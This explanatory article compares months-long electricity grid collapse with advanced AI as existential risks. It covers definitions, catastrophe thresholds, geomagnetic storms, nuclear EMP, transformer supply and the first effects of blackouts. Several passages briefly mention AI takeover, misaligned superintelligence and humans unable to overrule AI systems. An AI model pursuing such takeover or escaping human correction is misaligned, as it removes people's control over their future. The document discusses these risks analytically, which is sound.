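# Grid failure and advanced AI as existential threats, and how global catastrophic risks are ranked

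## What is being compared, and what "existential" means

Global catastrophic risks are risks of events that would seriously harm civilisation worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or an asteroid impact. Existential risks are the most extreme of these, in which humanity would die out or permanently and drastically lose its future prospects. Academics, governments and charities rank these risks, sometimes to understand them and sometimes to decide what to fund. Many of the lists include advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but few include a long collapse of the electricity grid. Some writers think leaving out grid collapse is a serious mistake.

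Richard Porter (2025) argues in *As AI Booms, US Ignores One Threat That Could Turn Off Everything*, a RealClearPolitics article, that fear of an AI takeover distracts from the risk of a total loss of electricity. AI depends on electricity, and he notes that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and that 62% of respondents to a Pew survey say they interact with AI several times a week or more.

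An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of energy, from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, for instance, that can damage electrical systems over a wide area. In *Why Do We Ignore the EMP Threat*, the EIS Council, an advocacy group, argues that people neglect the threat because it is invisible and makes poor television, because no agency is responsible for a problem that falls between engineering, defence and space weather, and because earlier warnings have not come true. Those failed warnings may have made people complacent, but they are also weak evidence that the people who gave them overrated the danger.

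The opposing view is that AI could end humanity and a blackout could not, so the two don't belong on one list. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, includes a classification by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh that gives this view some support. He rates the existential potential of space weather, the main natural threat to grids, as low, and that of AI, nuclear war, biological agents and climate change as much more uncertain. Calling AI's potential uncertain is a weaker claim than saying AI would probably cause extinction.

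According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also acknowledge possible existential consequences. The article calls a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack arguably the most pressing threat today. If such an attack took out the power supply, it would be both Porter's catastrophe and the AI catastrophe, and it isn't obvious which list it should go on.

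### What "existential" covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord defined it in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, whatever the death toll, which makes it hard to count a blackout as an existential risk.

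A blackout could in principle qualify as existential by killing everyone, but that is very hard to picture. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) ask how any extinction risk starts doing damage, grows to global scale and reaches everyone. A blackout can't directly reach the hundreds of millions of people who now have no mains electricity, so it could kill them only by setting off something else.

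The more plausible way for grid failure to qualify as an existential risk is that the survivors never rebuild. Bostrom calls this a "crunch", in which human life continues in some form but its potential is permanently thwarted. Anyone who classifies grid failure as an existential risk therefore has to argue that recovery would fail, and a large number of deaths in the first year does not establish that.

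The US Congress chose a narrower meaning in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act's definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limits existential risk to the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This excludes a permanent loss of industry and a future in which people live under AI systems they can never again overrule, both of which Bostrom's definition would include.

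Other writers apply "existential" to a country. Chuck Brooks, in *The EMP Threat*, warns of "an existential vulnerability to the United States". This use is reasonable, and an American official may well care more about that threat than about any risk Bostrom describes. But a country can collapse while humanity survives, so a writer who switches from one sense to the other makes grid failure look like an extinction risk without arguing that it is one.

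The philosophers' definition has critics. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call the field's dominant approach flawed and risky to rely on, and want more varied definitions and frameworks. Their criticism bears on the grid because a definition centred on humanity's long-run potential favours hazards that might end that potential, AI above all, over disasters that would kill tens of millions of people and then pass.

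### Three thresholds and one blackout

Authors have tried to set numerical thresholds for the wider category of global catastrophic risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, drew the line at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, as Baum (2009) reports in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, put it at 10% of the world's population, now a little over 800 million people. Luke Kemp and colleagues later proposed 25%, plus severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to set apart catastrophes without historical precedent. Congress gave no number in the Act, which defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation "at the global scale".

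Suppose a solar storm blacks out much of North America for a year, 30 million people die, and the damage comes to $15 trillion. These figures are invented. The 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of its death toll, is a useful real comparison.

| Threshold | Invented blackout (30 million dead) | 1918 influenza (up to 100 million dead) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | Passes on both counts | Passes |
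| 10% of the world's population | Fails, at under 0.4% | Fails, at 5.4% |
| 25% of the world's population, plus disruption of critical systems | Fails | Fails |
| Significant harm to civilisation at the global scale (US Act) | Arguable | Probably passes |

Better estimates of the damage could not close a gap that size. North America, from Canada to Panama, has roughly 600 million inhabitants, so even a blackout that killed everyone there would fall short of the 10% threshold. Grid failure could reach it only if the loss of North American power also killed people elsewhere, for example by stopping food exports, or if grids on several continents failed together.

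The Act is "arguable" because of some odd drafting. Congress also defined "global catastrophic and existential threats", and that definition covers threats that could lead to the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure *or* to significant harm to human civilisation. Read literally, it makes a collapse of the American grid alone a global catastrophic threat, even if it is not a global catastrophic risk. The statute's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. They do not include grid failure, and Sundaram and Mani find the selection criteria unclear.

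Very few events in history have reached the 10% threshold. Covid-19 has 7 million recorded deaths, below even the 10 million threshold, though upper estimates reach 20 million. Sundaram and Mani count only the Black Death and a much-contested prehistoric population collapse, which some researchers link to the eruption of Mount Toba. They say the Black Death killed over half the world's population, but that looks more like the toll in the worst-hit parts of Europe. The thresholds are all somewhat arbitrary, and the label "global catastrophe" covers everything from an event that kills 10 million people to one that kills everyone, about 800 times as many.

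### Hazards, vulnerabilities and risk factors

Most lists of catastrophes list hazards, the events or agents that start the harm. Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited volume covers general AI, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risks 2026* includes AI in military decision-making. Neither has a heading for grid failure. This may be partly because a fragile grid is a vulnerability rather than a hazard. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a hazard, such as a solar storm, do great harm.

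Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write the relation as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". They use "exposure" to mean the points where the two meet. An earthquake is a risk only where buildings that can collapse stand in an earthquake zone. The formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure. It has no units and is of little use for calculation, but it shows that reducing any one factor to zero eliminates the risk. Engineers can't stop solar storms, but they can reduce the risk by changing the grid.

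Liu and colleagues describe national electricity grids, which are centralised and similar in design, as a vulnerability that societies have carelessly created. AI is harder to classify, and they put it in several categories. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) whose aims diverge from humanity's is a hazard. AI surveillance is a tool that might stop someone from engineering a pandemic but might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It could also upset nuclear deterrence by revealing weapons that a state thought were hidden. In that role AI is a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

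Oddly, misaligned AI also appears in their table of "intended vulnerabilities", beside security holes that intelligence services keep open on purpose. Perhaps they list it there because people would build it deliberately, but elsewhere in the chapter they treat AI as a technology that poses a direct hazard.

Grid loss can be a risk factor too. A year without power in a nuclear-armed state might make war more likely, and a careless ranking would then count the war's deaths under both grid failure and war. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues use a further category, latent risk, for dangers that today's arrangements create but that become active only when conditions change, particularly after another catastrophe. Dependence on electricity fits this well, since it might do little harm until a pandemic left grid control rooms without staff.

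*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead classifies a catastrophe by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads across the world, and why nobody prevented or contained it. For example, a large asteroid becomes a global catastrophe if humanity cannot deflect it and the impact raises dust that spreads around the planet and blocks enough sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply.

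The invented blackout fits two of these well. Electricity and water fail, followed by the food and health systems that keep the population at its present size. Prevention fails if, for example, nobody has stocked spare equipment. Global spread is harder to explain. Avin and colleagues observe that a regional failure, such as a crop failure, falls far short of a global catastrophe unless some mechanism spreads it. Power lines wouldn't carry the blackout worldwide, since North America and Europe share no grid. It would need a hazard that strikes several continents at once, as a very large solar storm might, or one that travels through computer networks. Weaponised AI, one of the paper's eight example scenarios, could spread more easily because software is easy to copy and networks already cross most borders.

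### How a grid works, and how it stops

Grids store little electricity compared with what they carry, so power stations must generate almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal level, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in most of the world. If it drops too far, automatic equipment cuts off some customers. Generators may also disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

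Large power stations use transformers to raise the voltage, because high-voltage lines waste less energy over long distances. Other transformers lower the voltage in stages near the customers. When a heavily loaded line fails, its current shifts at once to the remaining lines. One of those may overload, and protective devices then disconnect it, which pushes still more current onto the rest. Engineers call this a cascading failure. In August 2003, one that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Carnegie Mellon University argues that newer, more distributed grids could isolate a disturbance and prevent a cascade, but much of today's network is older.

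Restarting a grid from a total shutdown is complicated because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that don't, such as some hydroelectric dams, and use them to start others. They add customers and generation in matched steps, then connect the separate working sections of the grid. If the equipment is intact, this takes hours or days, and most customers in 2003 had power back within about two days. A blackout would last many months only if something worse happened, such as the loss of many large power transformers at once. Manufacturers build them to order, and replacing one can take years.

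### What artificial general intelligence means

Arguments about AI takeover usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, however. Small Wars Journal describes AGI as something that could match or exceed humans "across a range of tasks", which, read literally, existing systems already do. Doing almost all intellectual work is much harder, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

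An AI catastrophe also wouldn't necessarily require AGI. Liu and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be sufficient but not necessary for an existential outcome, since human-level systems, or narrow ones combined with other technologies, could pose their own dangers.

### The questions a ranking has to answer

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must report expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. These estimates provide part of what a ranking needs. Keeping them separate is useful because multiplying likelihood by harm gives the expected loss, which can be the same for a disaster the world could recover from and one it could not. A 1% chance of the invented blackout has the same expected death toll, 300,000, as roughly a 1 in 27,000 chance that everyone dies.

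Anyone ranking catastrophic risks has to explain how each catastrophe would happen, step by step from the trigger to the deaths, and estimate how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether the loss would be permanent. They also have to identify which other risks could cause it and which it would make worse.

The largest risk isn't necessarily the one where another million dollars would do the most good, because risks also differ in how much extra effort would reduce them. Avin and colleagues similarly warn that measures that help against several catastrophes don't automatically deserve priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost still matter. David Denkenberger and colleagues have tried to model whether additional money would do more good if spent on preparing for grid loss or on AI safety.

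## What could cut off electricity for months across a continent

To keep a continent without power for months, something would have to destroy equipment over a huge area faster than manufacturers could replace it. The main possible causes are geomagnetic storms, in which solar eruptions disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and nuclear explosions high above the ground. A large cyberattack might also do it.

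### From the Sun to the transformer

A severe geomagnetic storm usually begins with a coronal mass ejection, in which the Sun throws out up to tens of billions of tons of magnetised gas. Roodman's *Geomagnetic Storms* (2015), written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), treats what follows as a sequence of chances. The gas may miss Earth. If it hits, the effect depends on its speed, which can reach about 3,000 kilometres a second, and on the direction of its magnetic field. *Geomagnetic disturbances and grid vulnerability* explains that energy pours into Earth's magnetosphere when the arriving field points south and stays that way.

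That energy strengthens electric currents high in the atmosphere, which make the magnetic field at ground level fluctuate. These fluctuations create an electric field, which is stronger when the magnetic field changes faster. Verma, Bor and colleagues (2026) note in *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* that resistive rock, such as that of the Appalachians, produces much stronger electric fields than the sediments of the coastal plain. Of the sites measured across the US Northeast, those with the highest and lowest 100-year electric fields are both in Virginia.

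Long power lines collect the resulting voltage. If the field runs along the line, the sum is simple:

voltage = electric field × length of line

In a hypothetical example, a 200-kilometre line in an electric field of 5 volts per kilometre picks up 1,000 volts. If the circuit through the line and back through the ground has a resistance of 4 ohms, 250 amperes flow, or about 83 in each of the line's three phases. That is above the 75 amperes per phase that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, chose in 2014 as the level at which owners must check a transformer for overheating.

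A thousand volts is tiny beside the 765,000 volts of the largest American lines, but the storm current still heats transformers. A transformer has coils wound round a steel core, and normal current magnetises that core one way and then the other, 50 or 60 times a second. Storm current changes so slowly that it acts like direct current and pushes the magnetism in one direction. During half of each cycle the core then saturates, meaning it can hold no more magnetism, and the excess strays into the windings and surrounding metal and heats them.

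Saturation also distorts the current and makes the transformer draw far more reactive power. This power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but operators need it to hold the voltage up. Saturation can therefore both overheat transformers and exhaust reserves of reactive power, and the New York State Reliability Council's *May Geomagnetic Storm* (2024) lists both dangers.

### Voltage collapse and transformer damage

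When reactive power runs short, the voltage can collapse and protective devices disconnect lines and power stations. This is roughly what happened in Québec in March 1989, when the provincial grid collapsed in about 90 seconds (Roodman puts it at 72) and more than six million people lost power. Yet Open Philanthropy's *Geomagnetic Storms*, a brief investigation from 2014, notes that the operator restored 83% of the power within nine hours. Repairs cost about $13 million.

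Two large transformers failed in Québec because the grid collapsed, not because storm currents burned them out. In *Coming Down to Earth* (2015), a later post in his series, Roodman explains that the collapse cut off a group of hydroelectric dams from the rest of the grid, and the transformers connected to the dams suddenly received more voltage than they could take.

A geomagnetic storm can also overheat and ruin transformers, though there are only a few real examples. The same 1989 storm damaged transformers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant stands on resistive rock beside conductive seawater, which is about the worst possible site, and even there the shutdown came 10 days after the storm. After a storm in October 2003, eight transformers in South Africa deteriorated over weeks or months. Engineers had thought the country was too near the equator to be at risk.

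Ramsis Girgis and Kiran Vedante, engineers at the transformer manufacturer ABB, argue that a blackout would largely prevent lasting transformer damage in a geomagnetic storm. Storm currents distort the electricity almost at once but take minutes or hours to heat a transformer, so protective equipment should disconnect it before it overheats. The result may be a very large blackout, but operators can switch the grid back on when the storm has passed. Roodman thinks they may be right, but notes that their model is proprietary, that they published almost no detail of how they tested it, and that their employer makes transformers.

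Tests on real equipment mostly support the engineers. Japanese companies ran 200 amperes through a scaled-down transformer of the type they thought most vulnerable. Its temperature rose by 110°C over 20 to 30 minutes and then levelled off. Finnish and Québec researchers got similarly reassuring results from full-size transformers. But these experiments generally used steady current, and the Finnish transformer was new and carried no normal load. A thirty-year-old transformer under heavy load might do worse in a real storm. American records support this possibility, since failures of high-voltage transformers rose after the stormy periods of 1982 and 1989.

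Roodman tries to reconcile all this by suggesting that moderate currents may do more harm over months than huge ones do in minutes, because they are too weak to trip the protection but strong enough to damage transformer insulation. If so, a very large storm might ruin hundreds of transformers over the following year, perhaps mostly at middle latitudes, and use up the spares. Or the transformers might fail so gradually that utilities keep pace. He could not tell which of these very different outcomes would follow.

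### How strong the worst storms have been

The benchmark for an extreme storm is the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs around the world but did little other harm because there was no grid to damage. Roodman compares it with storms that modern grids have survived in the second post of his *Geomagnetic Storms* series (2015). The most useful measure is the Dst index, which tracks, in nanotesla, how much a storm weakens the magnetic field at low latitudes. Scientists estimate that Carrington reached about −850. The 1989 storm reached −589, the record since measurements began in 1957. Carrington was therefore about 1.4 times as strong on this index. On the other measures Roodman compares, such as the intensity of the solar flare, it was no more than twice as strong as modern events.

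In July 2012 a coronal mass ejection as fast as Carrington's left the far side of the Sun and crossed the Earth's orbit, missing the planet. A spacecraft in its path measured it closely. Researchers estimated that a direct hit would have produced a Dst between −480 and −1,182, depending on the magnetic alignment. The strongest estimate is again twice the 1989 value, but the weakest is below it. The same team later simulated the electric fields on the ground, which might have been comparable to those of 1989 or 2003, or slightly larger.

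The alarming estimates come mainly from John Kappenman, a consultant who expected a once-in-a-century storm to be about 10 times as strong as the one that hit Québec. He calculated that such a storm would put 365 of some 2,146 American high-voltage transformers at risk of permanent damage, in regions where 130 million people live. A widely cited National Research Council report repeated the figures.

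Roodman traced the factor of 10 to a ratio between two rates of magnetic change, 4,800 nanotesla per minute in Sweden in 1921 and 479 in Québec in 1989, and he doubts both figures. Kappenman inferred the Swedish figure, which nobody measured, from a report that the electric field had reached 20 volts per kilometre. Roodman traced that report to David Stenquist, a Swedish telegraph engineer who estimated the field by looking at which wires had melted. Copper wires had melted, which implied at least 6.3 volts per kilometre, but iron wires had not, which ruled out 20. Stenquist settled on about 10, but later authors cited 20 as a value he had recorded. Correcting this error halves the Swedish estimate to about 2,500 nanotesla per minute.

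The comparison is also uneven because the Swedish number is an isolated peak, whereas 479 describes conditions around Québec. The highest reading anywhere in 1989 was 1,994, in Denmark, and a Swedish observatory recorded 2,688 in 1982. The 1921 storm may not have exceeded the storms of the 1980s. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed Kappenman's worst case in 2011 and was not convinced it was plausible.

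This is a strong criticism of the factor of 10. It is weaker evidence that a storm twice as strong as the one in 1989 would be harmless, because damage does not necessarily rise in proportion to a storm's strength.

### How likely another Carrington is

In a 2012 paper, Pete Riley estimated the chance of another Carrington-strength storm at 12% per decade, a figure the press eagerly reported. Roodman challenges this estimate in his third post for Open Philanthropy, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums.

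The dispute is about the tail of the distribution, or how quickly storms become rarer as they get stronger. Riley assumed a power law. Under one power law, for example, a quarter of storms fall between 200 and 400 nanotesla, an eighth fall between 400 and 800, and the share keeps halving with each doubling of strength. Under an exponential distribution, the share might instead halve with every extra 100 nanotesla, which makes giant storms far rarer. Extreme value theory allows for either shape, or for a hard upper limit, and the choice depends on which best fits the largest observed storms.

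Roodman analyzed 373 geomagnetic storms from 1957 to 2014, or about 65 per decade. A power law fitted to them gives each storm a 0.3% chance of reaching Carrington strength, which implies a 17.6% chance of such a storm per decade. A more flexible curve, which fits the big storms better, gives each storm a chance of about 0.005%, which implies 0.33% per decade (95% confidence interval 0 to 4%).

He admits that 0.33% looks low. At that rate, there was only about a 6.6% chance of a Carrington event in the 20 decades since the industrial revolution, and one happened. His data also leave out 1859 itself. One event in the 167 years from 1859 to 2026 works out to about 6% per decade, but this is an overestimate because the period starts with the event being counted. Six decades of data are too few to be sure, but the upper part of Roodman's interval therefore seems a better guide than his central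 estimate, and Riley's 12% still looks too high.

### May 2024 and the newer models

In May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in over two decades hit the Earth. Wilkerson, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, report that its Dst index reached −406 and cite an analysis that classed it as a 1-in-12.5-year event by magnitude and a 1-in-41-year event by duration. The storm induced a current of 113 amperes in one transformer in New Zealand.

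North American grids coped well with the May 2024 geomagnetic storm. According to NERC (2024), operators got warning calls six hours before it began and prepared their systems. NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024) lists isolated effects on transformers, voltage equipment, breakers and filters. The system remained stable and served all connected customers throughout the three days, according to *Gannon Storm*, a NERC presentation (Olson, 2025).

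This is good evidence that forecasting and operating procedures work in a storm of that size. It is much weaker evidence about a Carrington event, since −406 is less than half of −850. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* suggests that visible damage begins between −300 and roughly −600. A storm in 2000 passed −300 without harming anything on the ground, and the 1989 storm reached roughly −600. The 2024 storm raises the lower end of that range, at least for a grid whose operators are ready.

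Researchers can now also model how magnetic disturbances lead to lost business. In *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical distributions to 39 years of storms, applied the resulting fields to a map of the American grid, and estimated which substations would fail. In their model, a 100-year storm produces peak fields of about 25 volts per kilometre, compared with isolated peaks of 12 in May 2024. It cuts off power to about 4.1 million people and costs $1.45 billion a day. A 250-year storm cuts off 5.7 million people and costs $2.04 billion a day. A later version of the work lowers these 250-year estimates to 5.1 million people and $1.81 billion a day.

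A blackout affecting 4.1 million people would be a serious disaster, but that is little more than 1% of Americans and about a thirtieth of the population in Kappenman's affected regions. An assessment commissioned in 2013 by Lloyd's, the insurance market, had put the number at 20 to 40 million for a Carrington-level storm. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (2021) objects that this assessment essentially assumed the ages and characteristics of the transformers.

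Oughton and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they model only transformer heating and leave out voltage collapse and cascading failures. That is fair for the total number of people who lose power, but less clearly so for blackouts lasting months. Voltage collapse mostly causes blackouts that end in hours or days, and two of their modeling choices raise the estimate. They expose every site to its own worst field at the same moment, which no real storm would do. They also count a substation as failed when its protective devices misoperate, which operators might reverse the same day.

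The model is also rough. Its correlation with currents measured in May 2024 ranged from 0.02 at the worst site to 0.70 at the best. Risk may rise sharply with storm strength. In a British model from *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure*, no network nodes failed in the smaller storms, but their probability of failure ranged from 2% to 40% in the more extreme ones. Its developers had to assign transformer designs at random because they had no detailed data.

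Recent official assessments of a repeat of the Carrington event are fairly moderate. In *What a Solar Superstorm Could Mean for the U.S*, Sobieszćzyk, Davis and Love (2026) expect disruption that could black out entire regions and, in the worst case, last days or weeks. A British government science body published worst-case scenarios in January 2026. According to the Space.com article *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*, these include regional outages and premature ageing of transformers, which could reduce the grid's capacity for months or years. Reduced capacity might mean rationing, which is far less severe than having no electricity.

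### Could the Sun do much worse?

All the storm statistics rest on a few decades of good measurements, so older evidence is valuable. Tree rings and ice cores contain sudden spikes in certain isotopes, which form when energetic particles strike the atmosphere. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) lists seven confirmed extreme events and two candidates in 15,000 years, or very roughly one every 1,500 years. The event of AD 774 delivered about a hundred times as many particles as the strongest events of recent decades.

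Solar particle storms are different from geomagnetic storms, which are the threat to the grid. The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field stop the particles before they reach the ground. Vasilyev and colleagues describe a danger to satellites, much of the fleet of which might fail at once. Extreme particle events typically accompany large coronal mass ejections, so a severe geomagnetic storm might well have come with them. Nobody knows how severe, because isotopes don't record the Dst index, a measure of geomagnetic storm strength.

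Other stars provide a second line of evidence. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (2024) used the Kepler space telescope to look for flares above 10³⁴ ergs, several times the energy of the Carrington flare, and found that each star produced roughly one per century. Earlier studies of similar stars found rates as low as one in 6,000 years, partly because they chose their stars differently.

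*Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) argues that the Sun probably produces superflares far less often than those stars, because even the AD 774 event falls below the superflare cut-off and a superflare in the past millennium is unlikely. Superflares may also occur without a mass ejection, and therefore without a geomagnetic storm. Simulations of active stars suggest that strong magnetic fields above the flare can hold the gas back. Superflares are therefore a weak reason to raise the estimated risk to grids. The ancient particle events are a somewhat better reason, mainly because they show how little of the Sun's range has been recorded with modern instruments.

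### From the chance of a storm to the chance of a long blackout

A once-in-a-century storm has a 1% chance of happening each year and a 99% chance of not happening. Over a decade, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Headlines tend to stop there, but 9.6% is the chance of the storm. To get the chance of a months-long blackout across a continent, one has to multiply by the probability that the storm, once it arrives, causes such a blackout:

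P(long blackout) = P(storm) × P(long blackout, given the storm)

The second factor requires that the storm ruin many transformers rather than just trip them, that replacements run out, and that operators be unable to route power around the gaps. Nobody has a good estimate of the probability that all of this happens, so the table uses three invented values for it.

| Chance that the storm causes a months-long continental blackout | Chance of that blackout per decade |
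|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 4.8% |

Oughton and colleagues' 100-year storm cuts off little more than 1% of Americans, so a 50% chance of a months-long blackout across a continent is hard to defend for a storm of that strength. A stronger storm would be more likely to cause such a blackout but less likely to happen. Roodman's upper limit of 4% per decade for a Carrington event, with an even chance that it causes the blackout, gives a risk of 2% per decade. His central estimate, with a 10% chance that the event causes the blackout, gives 0.03%. Better astronomy would narrow that gap a little, but much of it comes from uncertainty about what happens inside transformers. In 2015 Roodman recommended funding more research because engineers can test transformers, even though they can't test the Sun, and that recommendation still seems right.

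### Nuclear pulses

A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) with several stages. The first lasts a tiny fraction of a second and can damage electronics, including the relays and control systems that run a grid. The last continues for minutes and drives currents through long lines, much as a geomagnetic storm does. Open Philanthropy's investigators wrote that a single weapon could have effects similar to a solar storm's over an area the size of the continental United States.

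Experts disagree about how much equipment would break. The EMP Commission, which the US Congress created, warned in 2004 and 2008 that an attack could cause a widespread collapse of the power system, with recovery possibly taking months or years. After a three-year study, the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute said in 2019 that it expected damage to some relays and a voltage collapse that might cover several states, but no nationwide blackout and no mass loss of large transformers.

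Much of this disagreement is about the pulse itself. Supporters of the commission objected that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse, and much of the relevant weapons data is secret. Each side could be right about the pulse it modelled. In 2019 a presidential order told federal agencies to assess the threat, and in 2021 the Department of Energy published benchmark pulses for testing equipment, so analysts can start from the same assumptions. They still need to work out how many relays would fail and how a grid behaves when it loses relays and voltage at once. A solar storm doesn't cause that combined loss, so the reassuring evidence from Québec and May 2024 applies only partly to a pulse.

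Both sides also leave open whether anyone would launch such an attack, which depends on the probability of nuclear war.

### Replacing transformers and protecting them

The length of a blackout after mass damage depends heavily on how fast manufacturers can supply large power transformers, and delivery times have lengthened. Verma and colleagues cite the Department of Energy's 2014 figure of 5 to 16 months from order to delivery. By 2024, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers, or about a year and a half to four years. Verma and colleagues assume replacement after 365 days in part of their analysis, which now looks optimistic.

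Those are waiting times in an ordinary market. After a catastrophe, governments would presumably give the worst-hit areas priority, and utilities could move transformers from less important sites. But priority helps little if hundreds of buyers have it. The United States has about 2,000 extra-high-voltage transformers, and utilities pool some spares through industry schemes. In 2017 the Department of Energy favoured relying on these schemes over building a federal reserve. They are suited to the loss of a few transformers, not Kappenman's 365.

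Prevention is cheaper if it works. TRC Companies' *Extreme geomagnetic disturbances impact NERC planning* describes NERC's two main standards for solar storms, TPL-007 for assessing vulnerability and EOP-010 for operating procedures. Grid owners can also install devices that block storm currents from entering through the ground connection. Kappenman thought $1 billion would protect the whole American grid this way, though Open Philanthropy's investigators warned that the cost might be higher. Canada spent $1.2 billion on upgrades in Québec alone. Blocking current in one place can also divert it to where it does more harm, so engineers have to analyse the whole network.

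Operators could instead shut down the grid when a dangerous storm approaches. That would protect the transformers, but it might last several days and would cause enormous economic damage, even if the storm turned out to be mild. Verma and colleagues tested a smaller version for Virginia, in which operators disconnect selected parts of the grid for six hours. They tried three ways of choosing the parts, and only one was worth its cost in all twelve storm scenarios. It avoided losses of up to $9.69 million a day for about $204,000 per intervention. Those benefits depend on the assumed 365-day wait for new transformers.

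### Which triggers could be global

A solar storm is the only natural trigger discussed here that could strike grids on several continents within a few days. The May 2024 storm drove strong currents through transformers in the United States, Mexico, New Zealand and Russia. Kappenman believed that a worst-case storm, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, could destroy transformers across the world. But the strongest fields tend to be patchy. They depend on latitude, rock and the layout of lines, and the extreme readings of 1982 and 1989 came from isolated stations. A global storm can therefore cause severe damage in only a few regions.

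The electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear weapon could affect an area about as large as a continent. Blacking out several continents would take several weapons, almost certainly as part of a wider nuclear war in which the blackout would be only one of the disasters. Voltage collapse is also regional, because it spreads only through connected lines.

Economic losses can spread to other continents. Verma and colleagues describe an earlier study of a 1989-sized storm, which assumed that the worst-hit areas lost 10% of their electricity and that replacing transformers took a year. The study estimated the worldwide loss at $2.4 to $3.4 trillion, about half of it in countries outside the directly affected zone. The transformer market is also international, so a country whose own grid survived could still wait years longer for its next order.

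## What happens to people when the power stays off

Replacing a transformer can take years, but people's food and water may run out in weeks. The death toll of a long blackout therefore depends mainly on how long stocks of fuel, water and food last, and whether people can replace them without electricity. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues distinguish services such as mobile phones, which fail within a day of losing something they depend on, from those such as farming, which take days or months to fail.

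### The first hours and days

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a good guide to the first few hours without power. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) gathered reports from emergency medical staff. Mobile networks were overloaded or failed as the batteries at their masts ran down, and in some areas people could not reach the emergency number. Traffic lights failed, which slowed ambulances, and most petrol stations could not pump fuel. No emergency medical service in Spain had a plan for a blackout.

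People who relied on medical equipment at home were in immediate danger. Home oxygen concentrators typically have no battery, and portable ones run for two to eight hours. Many patients went to hospitals, where generators kept essential equipment working. At least one person died because a home ventilator stopped.

Hospitals can keep running as long as they have diesel for their generators. Under accreditation rules, American hospitals are expected to plan for 96 hours without outside support, but they don't have to store four days of fuel. Once their fuel runs out they need deliveries, and fuel depots need electricity too. Governments can prepare by installing generators at chosen depots and deciding in advance who gets fuel first. Castro-Delgado and colleagues also recommend satellite phones, analogue radios and registers of patients who have medical equipment at home. These measures could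 get a country through days or perhaps weeks without power, but they don't increase the supply of diesel.

The next problem is water, because most cities pump it and their tanks often hold only about a day's supply, though some systems run by gravity from reservoirs in the hills. Sewage that can't flow downhill also needs pumps, and when they stop it backs up into streets and rivers. Disease could then kill people even if they have plenty to eat. Generators at waterworks would prevent much of this. Where the pumps stay off, it would help to boil water or treat it with household chlorine, and to dig latrines.

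*Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes that people could meet nearly everyone's needs for water, sanitation, medicine and transport without industry, at least in the short and medium term. This conclusion is more believable for a village with a well than for a city of 10 million people.

### Fuel and food run down

Refineries and pipelines need electricity, so fuel supplies fall just as more people start using generators. The shortage can also make the blackout worse. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts stopped equipment at gas wells and along pipelines, which left gas-fired power stations with less fuel.

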